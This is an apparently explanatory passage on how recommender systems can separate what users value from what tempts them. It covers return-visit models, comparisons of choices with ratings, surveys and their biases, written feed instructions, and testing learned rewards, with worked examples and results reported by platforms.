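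Neither approach detects later regret if the trusted signal comes from the moment of viewing. At one in the morning, Ana wants to see the next clip about the celebrity feud, so she doesn't tap "see less often". In the Twitter model, lingering for more than 20 seconds was stronger evidence of value than favouriting a tweet, so Ana's hours of watching could count as evidence that she values the clips. To capture what she thinks at breakfast, the newspaper or platform would need an anchor collected then, such as her answer to a survey.

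## Using return visits and choices to separate value from impulse

Users decide to reopen an app before any clip can tempt them, so that decision may be better evidence of what they value than what they do in the app late at night. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) proposes inferring the utility of content from when users return. Platforms already log every visit, so the method needs no surveys or special buttons.

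People also reopen an app on impulse, sometimes minutes after closing it, so a return isn't proof of value. The method separates impulse from value by assuming that impulse fades faster. A useful session therefore keeps Ana coming back over a longer period than one that just left her craving more.

### How one session leads to another

The model is a Hawkes process, in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. Seismologists use similar models for earthquakes. Here the events are Ana's visits, and the rate at which she visits at time $t$ is

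$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t' < t} \left[\alpha_1(t')\,\beta_1 e^{-\beta_1 (t-t')} + \alpha_2(t')\,\beta_2 e^{-\beta_2 (t-t')}\right]$$

The base rate $\mu$ covers visits she would make anyway. The sum runs over her past sessions, each at a time $t'$. Each session directly triggers, on average, $\alpha_1$ extra visits through impulse and $\alpha_2$ through utility. The impulse effect decays at rate $\beta_1$, and the utility effect decays at the slower rate $\beta_2$.

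Suppose a session has a strength of 0.4 for both, with daily decay rates of 2 for impulse and 0.1 for utility. It then adds the following to Ana's rate of visits per day:

| Time since the session | Added by impulse | Added by utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.800 | 0.040 |
| 1 day | 0.108 | 0.036 |
| 2 days | 0.015 | 0.033 |
| 7 days | less than 0.000001 | 0.020 |

The impulse and utility terms each eventually add 0.4 visits. But 86% of the impulse visits come within a day, while half of the utility visits come after more than a week.

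The extra visits trigger more visits. If every session has a total strength of 0.8, one visit starts a chain of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 visits on average, including itself. At a total strength of 1, the expected length of the chain would be infinite, so Agarwal and colleagues limit each strength to 0.5.

Content enters through the strengths. Each item has a known list of features, and $v_S$ is the average of these lists over the items in session $S$. Ana has two unknown lists of weights, $u_1$ for moreishness and $u_2$ for utility, and

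$$\alpha_1 = \phi(v_S \cdot u_1), \qquad \alpha_2 = \phi(v_S \cdot u_2), \qquad \phi(x) = \frac{x+1}{4}$$

This reward is also feature-based, but the analyst fits it to return visits instead of clicks. With an estimate of $u_2$, the system can rank items by $v \cdot u_2$ and ignore $u_1$.

To estimate the weights, a computer looks for the values that make the recorded visits at times $t_1, t_2, \dots$ over a period $T$ most probable. The likelihood is

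$$L = \left(\prod_i \lambda(t_i)\right) \exp\left(-\int_0^T \lambda(t)\, dt\right)$$

The product is large when the rate was high at the moments Ana arrived. The exponential is small when the rate was high overall, so the days she stayed away also count as evidence.

### When the data can separate the two terms

Agarwal and colleagues prove that unlimited data from this process would single out one set of weights and decay rates. The theorem has four main conditions:

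- The two decay rates are positive and different.
- The strengths depend on the session's features through a known formula, such as the one above.
- What a session contains doesn't depend on when Ana visited before.
- Her sessions vary enough to reveal the weight of every feature, and the content stays the same during at least one stretch of time.

The proof starts with the stretch of unchanging content, where the strengths are constant and the effect of a session is therefore a sum of two exponential curves. A result from 1961 shows that only one pair of decay rates can produce a given sum. Once the rates are known, comparing sessions with different content gives the weights, much as in linear regression. A second theorem states that the maximum likelihood estimates approach the true values as the amount of data grows.

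This improves on using session lengths, which can be identical whether a feed is worth 49 or 1 to Ana. But the theorem only separates an effect that fades quickly from one that fades slowly. Calling the slow one utility is an assumption about people, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that every such method needs an assumption of this kind.

The third condition is that the recommender may use Ana's tastes, but not the timing of her earlier visits. This is hard to meet on a working platform. For example, if an app saves its most sensational clips for people who have been away for a week, the content depends on timing and the proof no longer applies.

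Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on simulated users with 1,000 items, ten features, a base rate of 0.3 and decay rates of 4 and 1. The errors in the estimated weights shrank with more data. The estimates of $u_1$ and $u_2$ were very poor when the decay rates were equal, and improved as the gap widened until the impulse rate was about four times the utility rate.

That second test used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each, all from one simulated user. A person who opened an app ten times a day would need 280 years to produce that many sessions. The paper suggests pooling the records of people who behave alike, which would make the method practical but blur the differences between them.

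The simulations then compared ranking by estimated utility with ranking by $u_1 + u_2$, a proxy for engagement. Ranking by utility reached the maximum strength of 0.5. Ranking by engagement did well when moreishness and utility pointed the same way, but fell to about half the maximum when they conflicted even slightly.

The sudden fall is partly due to the design. The items came in ten clusters, so a slight conflict was enough to move the whole top ten from the most useful cluster to one with no utility for the user. "Half" also understates the loss, because the formula for $\phi$ gives a strength of 0.25 to an item with a utility score of zero. In another test, engagement ranking did worst when few of the available items were useful.

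The model generated all these data, so the experiments show that the estimation works if people behave as the model assumes. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested those assumptions on real users.

### Habits that look like utility

The model leaves out long-term addiction, in which people keep coming back whatever their visits are like. This omission matters more than any of the technical conditions. If Ana opened the app every morning regardless of what it had shown her, most of those visits would go into the base rate and do little harm to the ranking. Content that creates the habit is more harmful. Suppose the feud clips leave her checking for news of the feud for weeks. Because those extra visits taper off slowly, the fit counts them as utility. The system then treats the clips as valuable to her and recommends more of them.

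The opposite error is also possible. A video that teaches Ana to fix her dripping tap may leave her with no reason to return, while the same advice spread over six padded episodes brings her back six times. The model also cannot represent a session that makes her less likely to return, because strengths are never negative. A terrible session can only raise her rate of visits by less than a good one would.

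Even satisfied users may stay away for a while. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models return rates with a separate variable for interest, which heavy use reduces. Under that model, a drop in visits after a week of good recommendations could mean that the user needs a break.

Agarwal and colleagues reply that earlier studies found a positive correlation between utility and retention (whether users keep coming back). They expect returns to be a better guide to utility than engagement on average, even if the model is only roughly right. That is plausible, but returns can still mislead for the users for whom accuracy matters most, because people with a compulsive habit can return more reliably than other users.

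### Retention as a reward on real platforms

No platform appears to have published a test of the two-speed model, but several have trained recommenders on some measure of whether users return. Spotify's *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) introduced "stickiness" models, which predict how strong a listening habit a user will form with an item. For podcasts, the ranking score is the chance that the user will try the show, multiplied by the number of days in the next 60 on which they would then listen to it. A show that 4% of people try and then play on 10 days scores 0.4, so it ranks above one that 10% try and then play on 2 days, which scores 0.2.

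A reward that takes 60 days to arrive comes too late to guide early recommendations of a new show. In *Impatient Bandits* (2025), Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues therefore forecast the reward and update the forecast every day as partial listening records come in. In their simulations, based on Spotify data, an algorithm that learned only from whether people came back to a show the next day kept choosing worse shows than one that used the longer record.

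Spotify then ran a two-month test involving hundreds of millions of users. For recently released shows, the new method led people to try nearly 30% more shows per recommendation seen and increased days of listening by more than 50%, with almost no change in how often it recommended those shows. Both groups had a recommender trained on the 60-day reward, so the test shows the benefit of learning that reward sooner, not whether the reward measures satisfaction. Spotify's researchers treat lasting habits as the route to satisfaction, which is reasonable for a weekly history podcast. But because the reward targets the habit itself, it can't be used to detect a bad one.

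Pinterest has used a narrower kind of return. In *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues trained a ranking model to predict whether a user would save an item and then either see it again among their saved items on the same day or tap on it there within a week. This partly addresses the attribution problem, because a visit to a saved recipe is easier to connect with the recommendation of that recipe than a visit to the app is. In a two-month test in 2025 with about 12 million users in each group, taps on saved items within a week rose by 1.18%, time spent by 0.39% and active users by 0.10%.

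The change also tended to increase saves for beauty, architecture and entertainment, and to reduce them for finance, health and quotations. Jiang and colleagues found that people often save items about health, parenting and crafts but return to them less. Someone who saves a stretching routine and does it from memory benefits without revisiting it, so a reward for revisits will undervalue such items.

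In a later Pinterest paper, *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), Wang, Ryzner and colleagues looked for early signs of retention. They studied people who had been active on at most one day a week for two weeks, to find which behaviour on a given day preceded two weeks with at least three active days each. About 4% of these people made that change. Saving items and exploring related ones in depth predicted it. Light browsing across many topics also seemed to predict it, but once the researchers controlled for how much each person had seen, it predicted a lower chance of the change.

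Wang and colleagues also found that people return sooner after longer sessions. The median return time was about 2.2 hours shorter after sessions of more than five minutes than after shorter ones. They present this as one step by which deeper activity leads to retention, but note that the evidence is observational. In the Hawkes model, an impulse would bring people back a couple of hours sooner, so this finding can't show that the longer sessions were worth more.

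An average improvement can hide harm to some users. In one of their launches, the team penalised items that people opened and left within one second. Overall home feed results improved, but longer measurement showed engagement and retention getting worse among less frequent users. The team shortened the limit to half a second for those users, and in a month-long test the trends in active users were then positive for both frequent and less frequent users.

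Gains in retention are usually tiny. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports a 0.021% rise in weekly retention on the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou, in a test on 20% of users. The paper calls this highly significant, but its claim that the rise reflects millions of additional active users can't be right, because 0.021% of a billion people is 210,000. Because the effects are so small, platforms need large tests, and most train on earlier signals that are supposed to predict retention.

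All these results count visits, taps or time, and none of them includes the users' own view of whether returning was worthwhile.

### Comparing what people choose with how they rate it

Another way to separate value from impulse is to use two kinds of evidence that mix them in different proportions. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give every item two qualities for each user. Enrichment $u$ is its inherent value to the user, and temptation $v$ is its immediate appeal. The user picks the available option with the highest choice score, and later rates it according to a feedback score:

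$$C = \lambda_C\, u + (1-\lambda_C)\, v, \qquad F = \lambda_F\, u + (1-\lambda_F)\, v$$

The key assumption is that $\lambda_F$ is larger than $\lambda_C$, because people reflect more when they rate something than when they choose it. Temptation may still affect ratings somewhat.

Suppose enrichment makes up a quarter of Ana's choice score for an item and three-quarters of her rating, and temptation makes up the rest of each. She gives a feud clip a choice score of 6.5 and a rating of 3.5. Solving the two equations gives an enrichment of 2 and a temptation of 8. A lecture with a choice score of 2 and a rating of 3 has an enrichment of 3.5 and a temptation of 1.5. Ana would choose the clip over the lecture and even rate it higher, although the lecture is worth more to her.

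The answer depends on the weights. If her ratings reflect enrichment alone, the clip has an enrichment of 3.5 and the lecture 3, so the order reverses. The method estimates the weights along with everything else, but Anwar and colleagues' proof is about which recommendations are best when the platform already has the weights. It doesn't show that choices and ratings are enough to determine them.

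A third source of evidence concerns what people do instead of using the platform. One of the authors once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD and returned it unwatched four months later, then finally saw it on a 15-hour flight. The film hadn't changed, but the alternatives had. The model therefore includes an outside option $o$, and the best item to recommend is the one with the highest value of

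$$P(\text{chosen})\, u + \big(1 - P(\text{chosen})\big)\, \mathbb{E}[u(o)]$$

Suppose that when Ana is recommended a demanding documentary, worth 8 to her, she chooses it 10% of the time, and when she is recommended a light science programme, worth 5, she chooses it 60% of the time. If she would otherwise be scrolling through something worth 2, recommending the documentary has an expected value of 2.6 and recommending the science programme 3.8. If she would otherwise be revising for an exam, worth 7, the expected values are 7.1 and 5.8. The documentary is now the better recommendation, mainly because she will probably ignore it and keep revising.

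These estimates require records of what the platform showed each user, what they chose, when they chose nothing, and how they rated what they consumed. They also require a short survey on how worthwhile users' alternatives are. The method assumes that the alternatives' choice scores follow a normal distribution and are unrelated to the alternatives' enrichment. The second assumption is doubtful, since the exam is both valuable and easy to put off.

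Anwar and colleagues simulated 1,000 users, 250 items and 100 outside options over 75 rounds, with random recommendations in the first 25. Their method gave users more enrichment than ranking by clicks, ratings, enrichment or temptation, even when it had to estimate the quantities from data. When the platform's items were better for people than the alternatives, ranking by clicks beat ranking by enrichment because it kept users away from those alternatives. Ranking by even a perfect measure of value therefore works poorly if people won't choose the top-ranked items.

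Another experiment used the MovieLens collection of 32 million film ratings. The collection doesn't record which films people were shown, so the researchers simulated the recommendations and treated the films people had rated as their choices. They also assumed that the ratings reflected enrichment alone. They fitted the model to this combination of real and simulated data, took the fitted values as the truth and simulated new choices from them. Their method again outperformed the alternatives, but the real ratings provided no independent check on whether it had found the films that enriched people.

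Choices can reveal something about what people value even without ratings. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) assumes that a person chooses the best option with some probability and otherwise chooses in a biased, random way. Under its axioms, the frequencies of people's choices reveal that probability and how they rank the options, but not how much more they value one than another. The model outperformed several standard ones on data about choices over time. But it has to assume that deliberate choices are the ones that reflect utility, just as Anwar and colleagues have to assume that ratings reflect it better than choices do.

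### What a more varied slate reveals

Engagement can be misleading even when users feel no temptation. In *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024), Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar consider users who always choose what is best for them from two recommended items and an outside option. Popular items have an average utility of 1 for everybody. Niche items have a high utility for a small fraction $p$ of users and −1 for the rest, which averages to zero across users. If $p$ is 1%, that small group gets a utility of 99 from each niche item. The outside option has an average utility of zero, and random variation affects every choice.

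For 1,000 users, the model gives these results in each round:

| What the platform shows | Users who choose an item | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| Two popular items to everyone | 845 | 1,862 |
| One popular and one niche item to everyone | 758 | 2,384 |
| A niche item only to the 10 who love them | 846 | 2,833 |

From the first row to the last, utility rises by 52% and engagement by about 0.2%. Engagement barely changes because each choice counts once, whether it is worth 1 or 99. The ten niche lovers already chose a popular item 84% of the time, so their engagement had little room to grow.

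To serve the ten niche lovers, the platform first has to identify them. If it shows everyone a niche item once, it loses 87 choices in that round. About 99 people pick the niche item, 89 of them by chance. If it then shows another niche item only to those 99, nearly all the chance pickers drop out, and within a few rounds it has found the niche lovers. From then on it gains about 1.6 choices a round, so it needs about 60 rounds to recover the loss. With a discount factor of 0.9, the gains would never make up for the loss, so a platform that maximised engagement would show popular items for ever.

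Besbes and colleagues prove that for any discount factor below 1, showing only popular items maximises engagement if niche lovers are rare enough. They also analyse a rule that first shows everyone both popular and niche items, then stops showing niche items to people who don't choose them. With a discount factor of 0.99 and very rare niche lovers, the rule lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises utility by 53.4%. The platform does this without measuring utility, by giving people the chance to show which kind of item they prefer.

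The gain depends on how intensely a few people love niche items. If niche lovers are ten times rarer, each gets about ten times as much from each item, because the model fixes the average at zero. In simulations with a smoother spread of tastes, the mixed slate still gave clearly more utility and slightly less engagement when high values were concentrated among few people.

A varied slate can also reveal what people can't resist. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which a short-video platform tried to get people to go to bed. Between one and five in the morning, it promoted short videos of celebrities telling viewers to get some rest. During the week of the campaign, late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and the effect lasted for weeks afterwards.

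Luo and colleagues explain that the recommender had shown some users too little celebrity content to learn that they liked it. The campaign supplied that evidence, and the system went on recommending similar videos. They describe this as correcting the system's inaccurate estimates of users' true preferences. That would be a clear gain in Besbes and colleagues' model, where people choose only what is good for them. The gain is less clear here, because the new evidence was that people would watch celebrities at two in the morning, when the platform was trying to get them to sleep.

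## Asking users what they value

The most direct way to find out whether Ana wants celebrity videos at two in the morning is to ask her. A platform can have her rate one video and use a model to predict how she would rate others. It can also let her describe what she wants from her feed. But people answer questions far less often than they click, and their answers often conflict with their clicks.

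### From a few answers to a score for every item

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Facebook uses surveys to rank its short videos, called Reels. The procedure has four steps:

1. Every day, Facebook picks some viewing sessions at random and asks, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" The answers run from 1 to 5.
2. Engineers weight the answers to correct for differences between the people who reply and everyone else, then reduce each answer to yes or no.
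3. They train a small model to predict a yes. Its inputs include the main ranking model's existing predictions of engagement, along with facts about the user and the video.
4. The small model scores every candidate video, and the score enters the ranking formula. Videos with high scores get a modest boost, and those with low scores move down.

The third step is an alternative to choosing the weights by hand. If people tend to answer no when asked about videos that the main model predicts they will comment on, the small model learns to lower a video's score for predicted comments.

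Facebook had previously inferred interests with a hand-made rule. Viewers agreed with 48.3% of the matches this rule picked, compared with 63.2% for the new model. Accuracy, which also counts the videos a method correctly leaves out, rose from 59.5% to 71.5%. These figures imply that viewers considered about 39% of all the videos a match, so always predicting "no" would have been about 61% accurate, which is higher than the old rule's accuracy.

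In a test with more than 10 million users, the new ranking increased high survey ratings by 5.4%, reduced low ones by 6.84% and raised total engagement by 5.2%. The change in ratings is better evidence of value than a rise in viewing time, because users gave the ratings themselves. But Facebook asked about interests, and the celebrity feud does interest Ana, so she could truthfully give a clip about it a 5 and still wish she had gone to bed.

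Models often predict users' survey answers poorly. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop whose 18 participants included staff from seven large platforms. Five of those platforms were already using surveys about individual items. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If both follow a normal distribution, such a model puts two items in the right order about 56% of the time, against 50% for guessing. This slight advantage can still improve a feed when it applies to hundreds of items a day, but the prediction for any one item is unreliable.

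Answers are also scarce. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou's survey appears on about 0.5% of video views and that users respond less than 2% of the time, which works out to under one answer per 10,000 views. When engineers train a single model on both answers and behavioural data, the answers have little influence because there are so few of them.

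Kuaishou solves this by giving the answers their own small set of parameters. Errors in predicting behaviour can't change these parameters, and errors in predicting answers can't change the main model. A further training term raises the main model's scores for videos that users called satisfying, relative to those they didn't. In a seven-day test in two parts of the app, "satisfied" answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and viewing time rose by about 0.5% in both.

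To check that the survey was valid, Li and colleagues showed that people engaged more than usual with videos they called satisfying and less with those they called dissatisfying. This suggests that people weren't answering at random. It can't show that the survey adds information beyond what behaviour provides, because that evidence would have to come from cases where people's answers and their engagement disagree.

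Quality scores are another non-engagement signal. They rate an item the same for every viewer, for example as clickbait or as authoritative. Using them can reduce engagement at first. Cunningham and colleagues report that when YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had more than recovered after three months. When Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years.

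### Who answers, and what the question is

Suppose the regional newspaper asks 1,000 readers whether a crime video was worth their time. Commuters rarely answer surveys, while evening readers often do.

| Readers | Number | Valued the video | Answer surveys | Answers | Positive answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commuters | 500 | 30% | 2% | 10 | 3 |
| Evening readers | 500 | 70% | 10% | 50 | 35 |

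In the survey, 38 of the 60 answers about the video (63%) are positive, although only half of the readers valued it. Now suppose that 60% of both groups valued the explanation of the council budget. Then 36 of the 60 answers about the explanation (60%) would be positive, and the newspaper would rank the video first even though more readers valued the explanation.

The usual correction, inverse propensity weighting, weights each answer by one over the probability that such a person would reply. A commuter's answer counts 1/0.02 = 50 times and an evening reader's counts 10 times. The video then has 3 × 50 + 35 × 10 = 500 positive answers out of a weighted total of 1,000, which is the correct 50%.

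Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024) used this method at TikTok in *USM*. They trained a second model to predict whether a user would submit a survey, partly from how many surveys the user had submitted before, and used its predictions as the weights. When they added the corrected survey model to the ranking, the share of survey answers in which users called a video inappropriate fell by 3.53%. The corrected model was also more accurate than the uncorrected one for the quarter of respondents least likely to reply.

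However, those people did reply, and the method can't check its predictions for people who never do. It also fails when willingness to answer depends on satisfaction. Suppose 1,000 similar readers see an article and half of them value it. If 6% of the satisfied readers answer but only 2% of the dissatisfied ones do, perhaps because dissatisfied readers have closed the app, the newspaper gets 30 positive answers and 10 negative ones. The model has no data that distinguishes the two groups, so it gives every answer the same weight and the estimate stays at 75%.

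The wording of the question matters too. Participants in the workshop said "worth your time" is a low bar and that it is hard to get answers below 4 on a five-point scale. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial change. They mention former employees' claims that Facebook asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched other measures of misinformation.

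Platforms may also choose the question that best predicts what they already want. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, compared three questions in 18 countries, with 58,000 to 77,000 answers to each. The questions were whether a video was worth the user's time, whether it matched their interests, and how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. Answers to the third question raised the accuracy of a forecast of next-day return from 78% to 83%, while the other two added almost nothing. Using predicted answers to the third question in the ranking increased sessions per user by 0.03% over 14 days and reduced "not interested" feedback by 2.6%.

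The third question makes sense for a team that wants return visits. But Ana might be very likely to return for the feud clips. A team that wants to know whether her visits are worthwhile has reason to keep asking if they were worth her time, even though her answers don't predict whether she comes back. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish longer-term value to users.

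### What Twitter's users said about their feeds

The Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues compared what an engagement-based ranking selects with what users say they want. Over about two weeks in February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from. For each tweet, they said whether they wanted to see others like it, how it made them feel and, if it was political, how it affected their view of each side.

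Overall, users liked the tweets the algorithm chose slightly better than recent tweets from accounts they followed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than the recent ones. The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24. They also left readers feeling worse about their political opponents. Users' choice of whom to follow can't explain these differences, because the comparison tweets also came from accounts they followed.

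The researchers then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets, out of roughly 20, that the person most wanted to see. This feed was less hostile than the algorithm's, almost entirely because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common. The feed also contained fewer tweets from political opponents.

This differs from what Agan and colleagues found on Facebook, where users' stated preferences favoured their own race or religion less than the ranking did. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may prefer their own political side on reflection as well as on impulse. If so, asking people what they want will not remove that preference from the feed, and counteracting it would be a decision about society rather than a correction of the user's reward. In their data, when a user had rated several tweets equally, choosing the less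 hostile ones greatly reduced hostility without increasing exposure to the user's own side.

The feed of preferred tweets was built from users' ratings of every candidate, whereas a platform would have to rely on weak predictions of those ratings. But it drew on only about 20 candidates, half of them chosen for engagement, so users who would have welcomed a civil tweet from an opponent may not have had one to choose. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey.

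### Instructions in plain language

A rating concerns an item that the user has already seen. An instruction such as "show me long history videos, even though I never click on them" can apply to thousands of items in advance. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, add such requests to the usual weighted score:

$$\text{score}(u,i,r) = \text{score}_{\text{base}}(u,i) + w_{\text{control}}\, v(u,i,r)$$

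The base score is the ordinary ranking score of item $i$ for user $u$, and $v$ estimates how well the item would satisfy the user's request $r$. A large language model could estimate $v$, but it would have to score every item again for each new request, which is impractical with billions of items.

Carroll and colleagues therefore used language models only to produce training examples. One model wrote requests that users of the MovieLens film site might make, and another scored how well particular films matched them. From 220,000 examples, the researchers trained two smaller networks. One turns the user and request into a list of numbers, $f(u,r)$, and the other does the same for the item, giving $g(i)$. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results approximates the language model's score:

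$$v(u,i,r) \approx f(u,r) \cdot g(i)$$

The system can compute $g(i)$ for every film in advance. A new request then requires only one new list, so the system can search the whole catalogue instead of rearranging the few items already in the feed.

In practice, the researchers got better results by ranking all the films on each measure and combining the ranks. They gave the request a weight of 0.995, but in a catalogue of 87,000 films the user's history still has a considerable effect. Suppose the other 0.005 goes to engagement, and Ana asks for calm films about the sea. The best match is 40,000th in her engagement ranking, so its combined rank is 0.995 × 1 + 0.005 × 40,000, or about 201. Another film is the 150th-best match and 1,000th for engagement, which gives about 154. Lower numbers are better, so the second film ranks higher.

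In a user study, 19 members of the film site Letterboxd spent eight minutes using genre and decade filters to find films, and eight minutes using the same filters plus written requests. On a seven-point scale, they rated their ability to express preferences at 6.2 with requests and 3.2 without, and their satisfaction with the recommendations at 5.7 with requests and 4.9 without. The share of recommended films they had already seen was 5% with requests and 15% without. They marked 16% of the films as interesting with requests and 14% without, but this difference was not statistically significant.

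The participants were film enthusiasts, some of them personal contacts of the researchers, and they rated recommendations without watching the films. The study shows that people like being able to describe what they want. It doesn't test whether they are glad a week later that the system followed their description, or what happens when their choices no longer match what they asked for.

Facebook now offers this kind of control on a much larger scale. In *Don't like your Facebook feed?*, Bell (2026) reported on 13 October that Meta wanted to know what users would rather see, "within reason". Users can steer both the main feed and Reels with written prompts, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Launches Prompt-Based Feed, Reels Customization* (2026). The tool is called Your Algorithm, and 24matins' *L'algorithme de Facebook va désormais écouter vos consignes* (2026) notes that Instagram and Threads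 already had it.

Most people may never use a control that asks what they value. Participants in the 2024 workshop expected generative AI to make controls more flexible, but doubted that people who ignore simple buttons would write whole sentences. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document on a setting that hides like counts, which 0.72% of users turned on when it was off by default and 35% left on when it was on by default. This gap also makes it harder to infer a preference from a setting, since many people seem to accept the company's default.

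### Motives that people don't put into words

Language models can also infer what people want without asking for instructions. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Behavior Latticing* that people often struggle to describe their own needs, and that current systems record what people do but not why. For example, a student who has a chatbot finish her homework may want to learn the subject but have too many commitments. A system that only repeats her past behaviour will offer to do the next assignment too.

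The method first uses a language model to turn a log, such as chat histories or screenshots taken over several days, into short factual observations. A reasoning model then groups observations that conflict or form a pattern, and proposes a motive for each group. It repeats the process on those motives to reach broader ones. The researchers call the result a lattice because each observation can belong to several groups.

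In their example, the inferred motive depends on which behaviours are grouped together. If someone who juggles administrative tasks also volunteers for extra work, the method might infer a tendency to take on too much. If the same person has important tasks unfinished, it might infer "productive procrastination". The two motives call for different help, and the juggling alone isn't enough to tell which one applies. The choice depends on the language model's unwritten assumptions about why people do things.

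Zhao and colleagues collected 174 ratings of these inferences and of those from an earlier method, on a scale from −3 to 3. The new inferences scored much higher for depth (1.17 versus −0.37) but somewhat lower for accuracy (1.30 versus 1.72). In a second study, an AI assistant observed 12 people's computer use for at least four days and proposed actions. Actions based on the inferred motives addressed people's underlying needs significantly better and were just as immediately useful.

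The researchers suggest that feeds could use such inferences, but they tested an assistant that proposes actions, which a person can judge one at a time. A wrong inference about someone's motive would be harder to correct in a feed that acted on it without telling them. A safer design would show Ana the inference, for example "you seem to watch these clips when you can't sleep", and let her confirm or reject it before it changed her recommendations.

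### When an instruction and later behaviour disagree

Suppose Ana asks for fewer feud clips. The system still shows her ten over the next month, and she watches seven. The system can treat those views either as the lapses she was trying to prevent or as a sign that she has changed her mind.

A recommender should follow a user's instruction mainly because she gave it deliberately, knowing what she usually does. If she always acted on her considered preferences, she would have had little need to ask. A system that lets what she watches override her request fails her when she finds it hardest to stop. It also teaches users that the controls don't work, so they have less reason to use them.

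Behaviour is also worth attending to, because people state only a small part of what they want and an old request may no longer apply. Their requests can also be too general. Someone who asks for less politics may mean less shouting, and still want the explanation of the council budget. The articles they choose can show what they meant. A request can also be an aspiration that the person has no real wish to pursue. Ana, for example, asks for documentaries every January and never opens them.

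More viewing data can't settle whether Ana has changed her mind, because the same views can support opposite decisions depending on how strong the designer thinks temptation is. Suppose the designer starts with a 10% probability that she has changed her mind, and assumes she would watch 70% of the clips if she had and 50% if she still meant her request but was easily tempted. If she watches seven out of ten, Bayes' rule gives a 20% probability that she has changed her mind. If the designer instead assumes that she would watch only 10% of the clips if she still meant her request, the same seven views give a probability above 99.9%.

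Every formula for combining the two sources requires this choice. In CTRL-Rec, somebody has to set the weight $w_{\text{control}}$, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that platforms could tune it in experiments or let users set it. If a platform tunes it to maximise engagement, users' behaviour will determine how closely the system follows instructions they wrote to restrain that behaviour. A weighted sum is also a poor fit for requests such as "never recommend me war films", because a high enough engagement score can outweigh them. A strict filter is more appropriate there.

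It seems reasonable for the system to treat requests to see less of something differently from requests to see more. If it wrongly keeps hiding the feud clips, Ana can search for them or withdraw her request, but if it wrongly brings them back, she faces the temptation she tried to avoid. Recommending documentaries she never opens wastes space and may send her to something worse, so the system has more reason to cut back on those if she ignores them. Either way, it can ask her whether the request still stands, preferably in the afternoon and not late at night, although people already ignore such questions and this would add more of them.

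### What people cannot report

Even a user who answers carefully can misremember. Bakhshi and colleagues asked their questions immediately after a video and displayed it beside the question, so that people didn't have to rely on memory. This makes answers about the video more accurate but leaves no time for regret to develop. Asking Ana at breakfast allows for regret, but by then she may remember the two clips that annoyed her and forget the 30 she enjoyed. The newspaper's weekly review is a compromise, because it comes later but shows readers the articles they are judging.

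Answering also takes effort. Yu and colleagues say they have not yet solved the problem of random answers. In the Twitter audit, people answered several questions about each of about 20 tweets. Milli and colleagues excluded those who failed attention checks, but couldn't rule out fatigue among the rest. Shorter surveys take less effort but provide less information, since Ana could answer "satisfied" both for a video that taught her something and for one that passed the time.

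People may also give answers that make them look good. A reader might praise the council coverage because they think a responsible citizen ought to want it. Asking indirectly can reduce this. Workshop participants told Cunningham and colleagues that "Does this post make you angry?" often gets significantly different answers from "Do you think this post would make people angry?" The indirect question is less embarrassing, but the answer is an opinion about other people and may not describe the reader.

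Finally, people can't rate what they have never seen. Kuaishou asks about a video only after the user has watched seven seconds or half of it, so it gets no ratings of videos that people skip at once. Meta's return survey can follow skipped videos too, but only those that the recommender selected. Some Letterboxd users who wrote requests were pleased to get films they had never heard of, but they still had to know roughly what to ask for. Ana is unlikely to request the evening classes that her feed has never shown her, or to report that they are missing. A platform could recommend a few items from outside her usual range and ask about those, but some of them would waste her time.

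## Testing a learned reward before and during use

Before the regional newspaper ranks articles by a learned reward, it needs evidence that a high score means what the designers intended. It must keep collecting that evidence after launch, because ranking by the reward changes the articles, the readers and the data.

### What clicks and viewing time leave open

Engineers usually test a model on held-out data, the part of the log not used for training. On the newspaper's screen with the crime video and the budget explanation, the fitted model gave the video a value of 1.79. In another model, the video could have a value of 0, with the 1.79 assigned to temptation instead. Both models predict the same clicks, so they do equally well in the test, but a designer would promote the video if they believed the first model and drop it if they believed the second.

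The test can still expose a bad model, because if neither version predicts what readers open, something is wrong with the features or the choice model. But good predictions don't guarantee good rewards, since in Shah and colleagues' grids the network that predicted moves best inferred the worst rewards.

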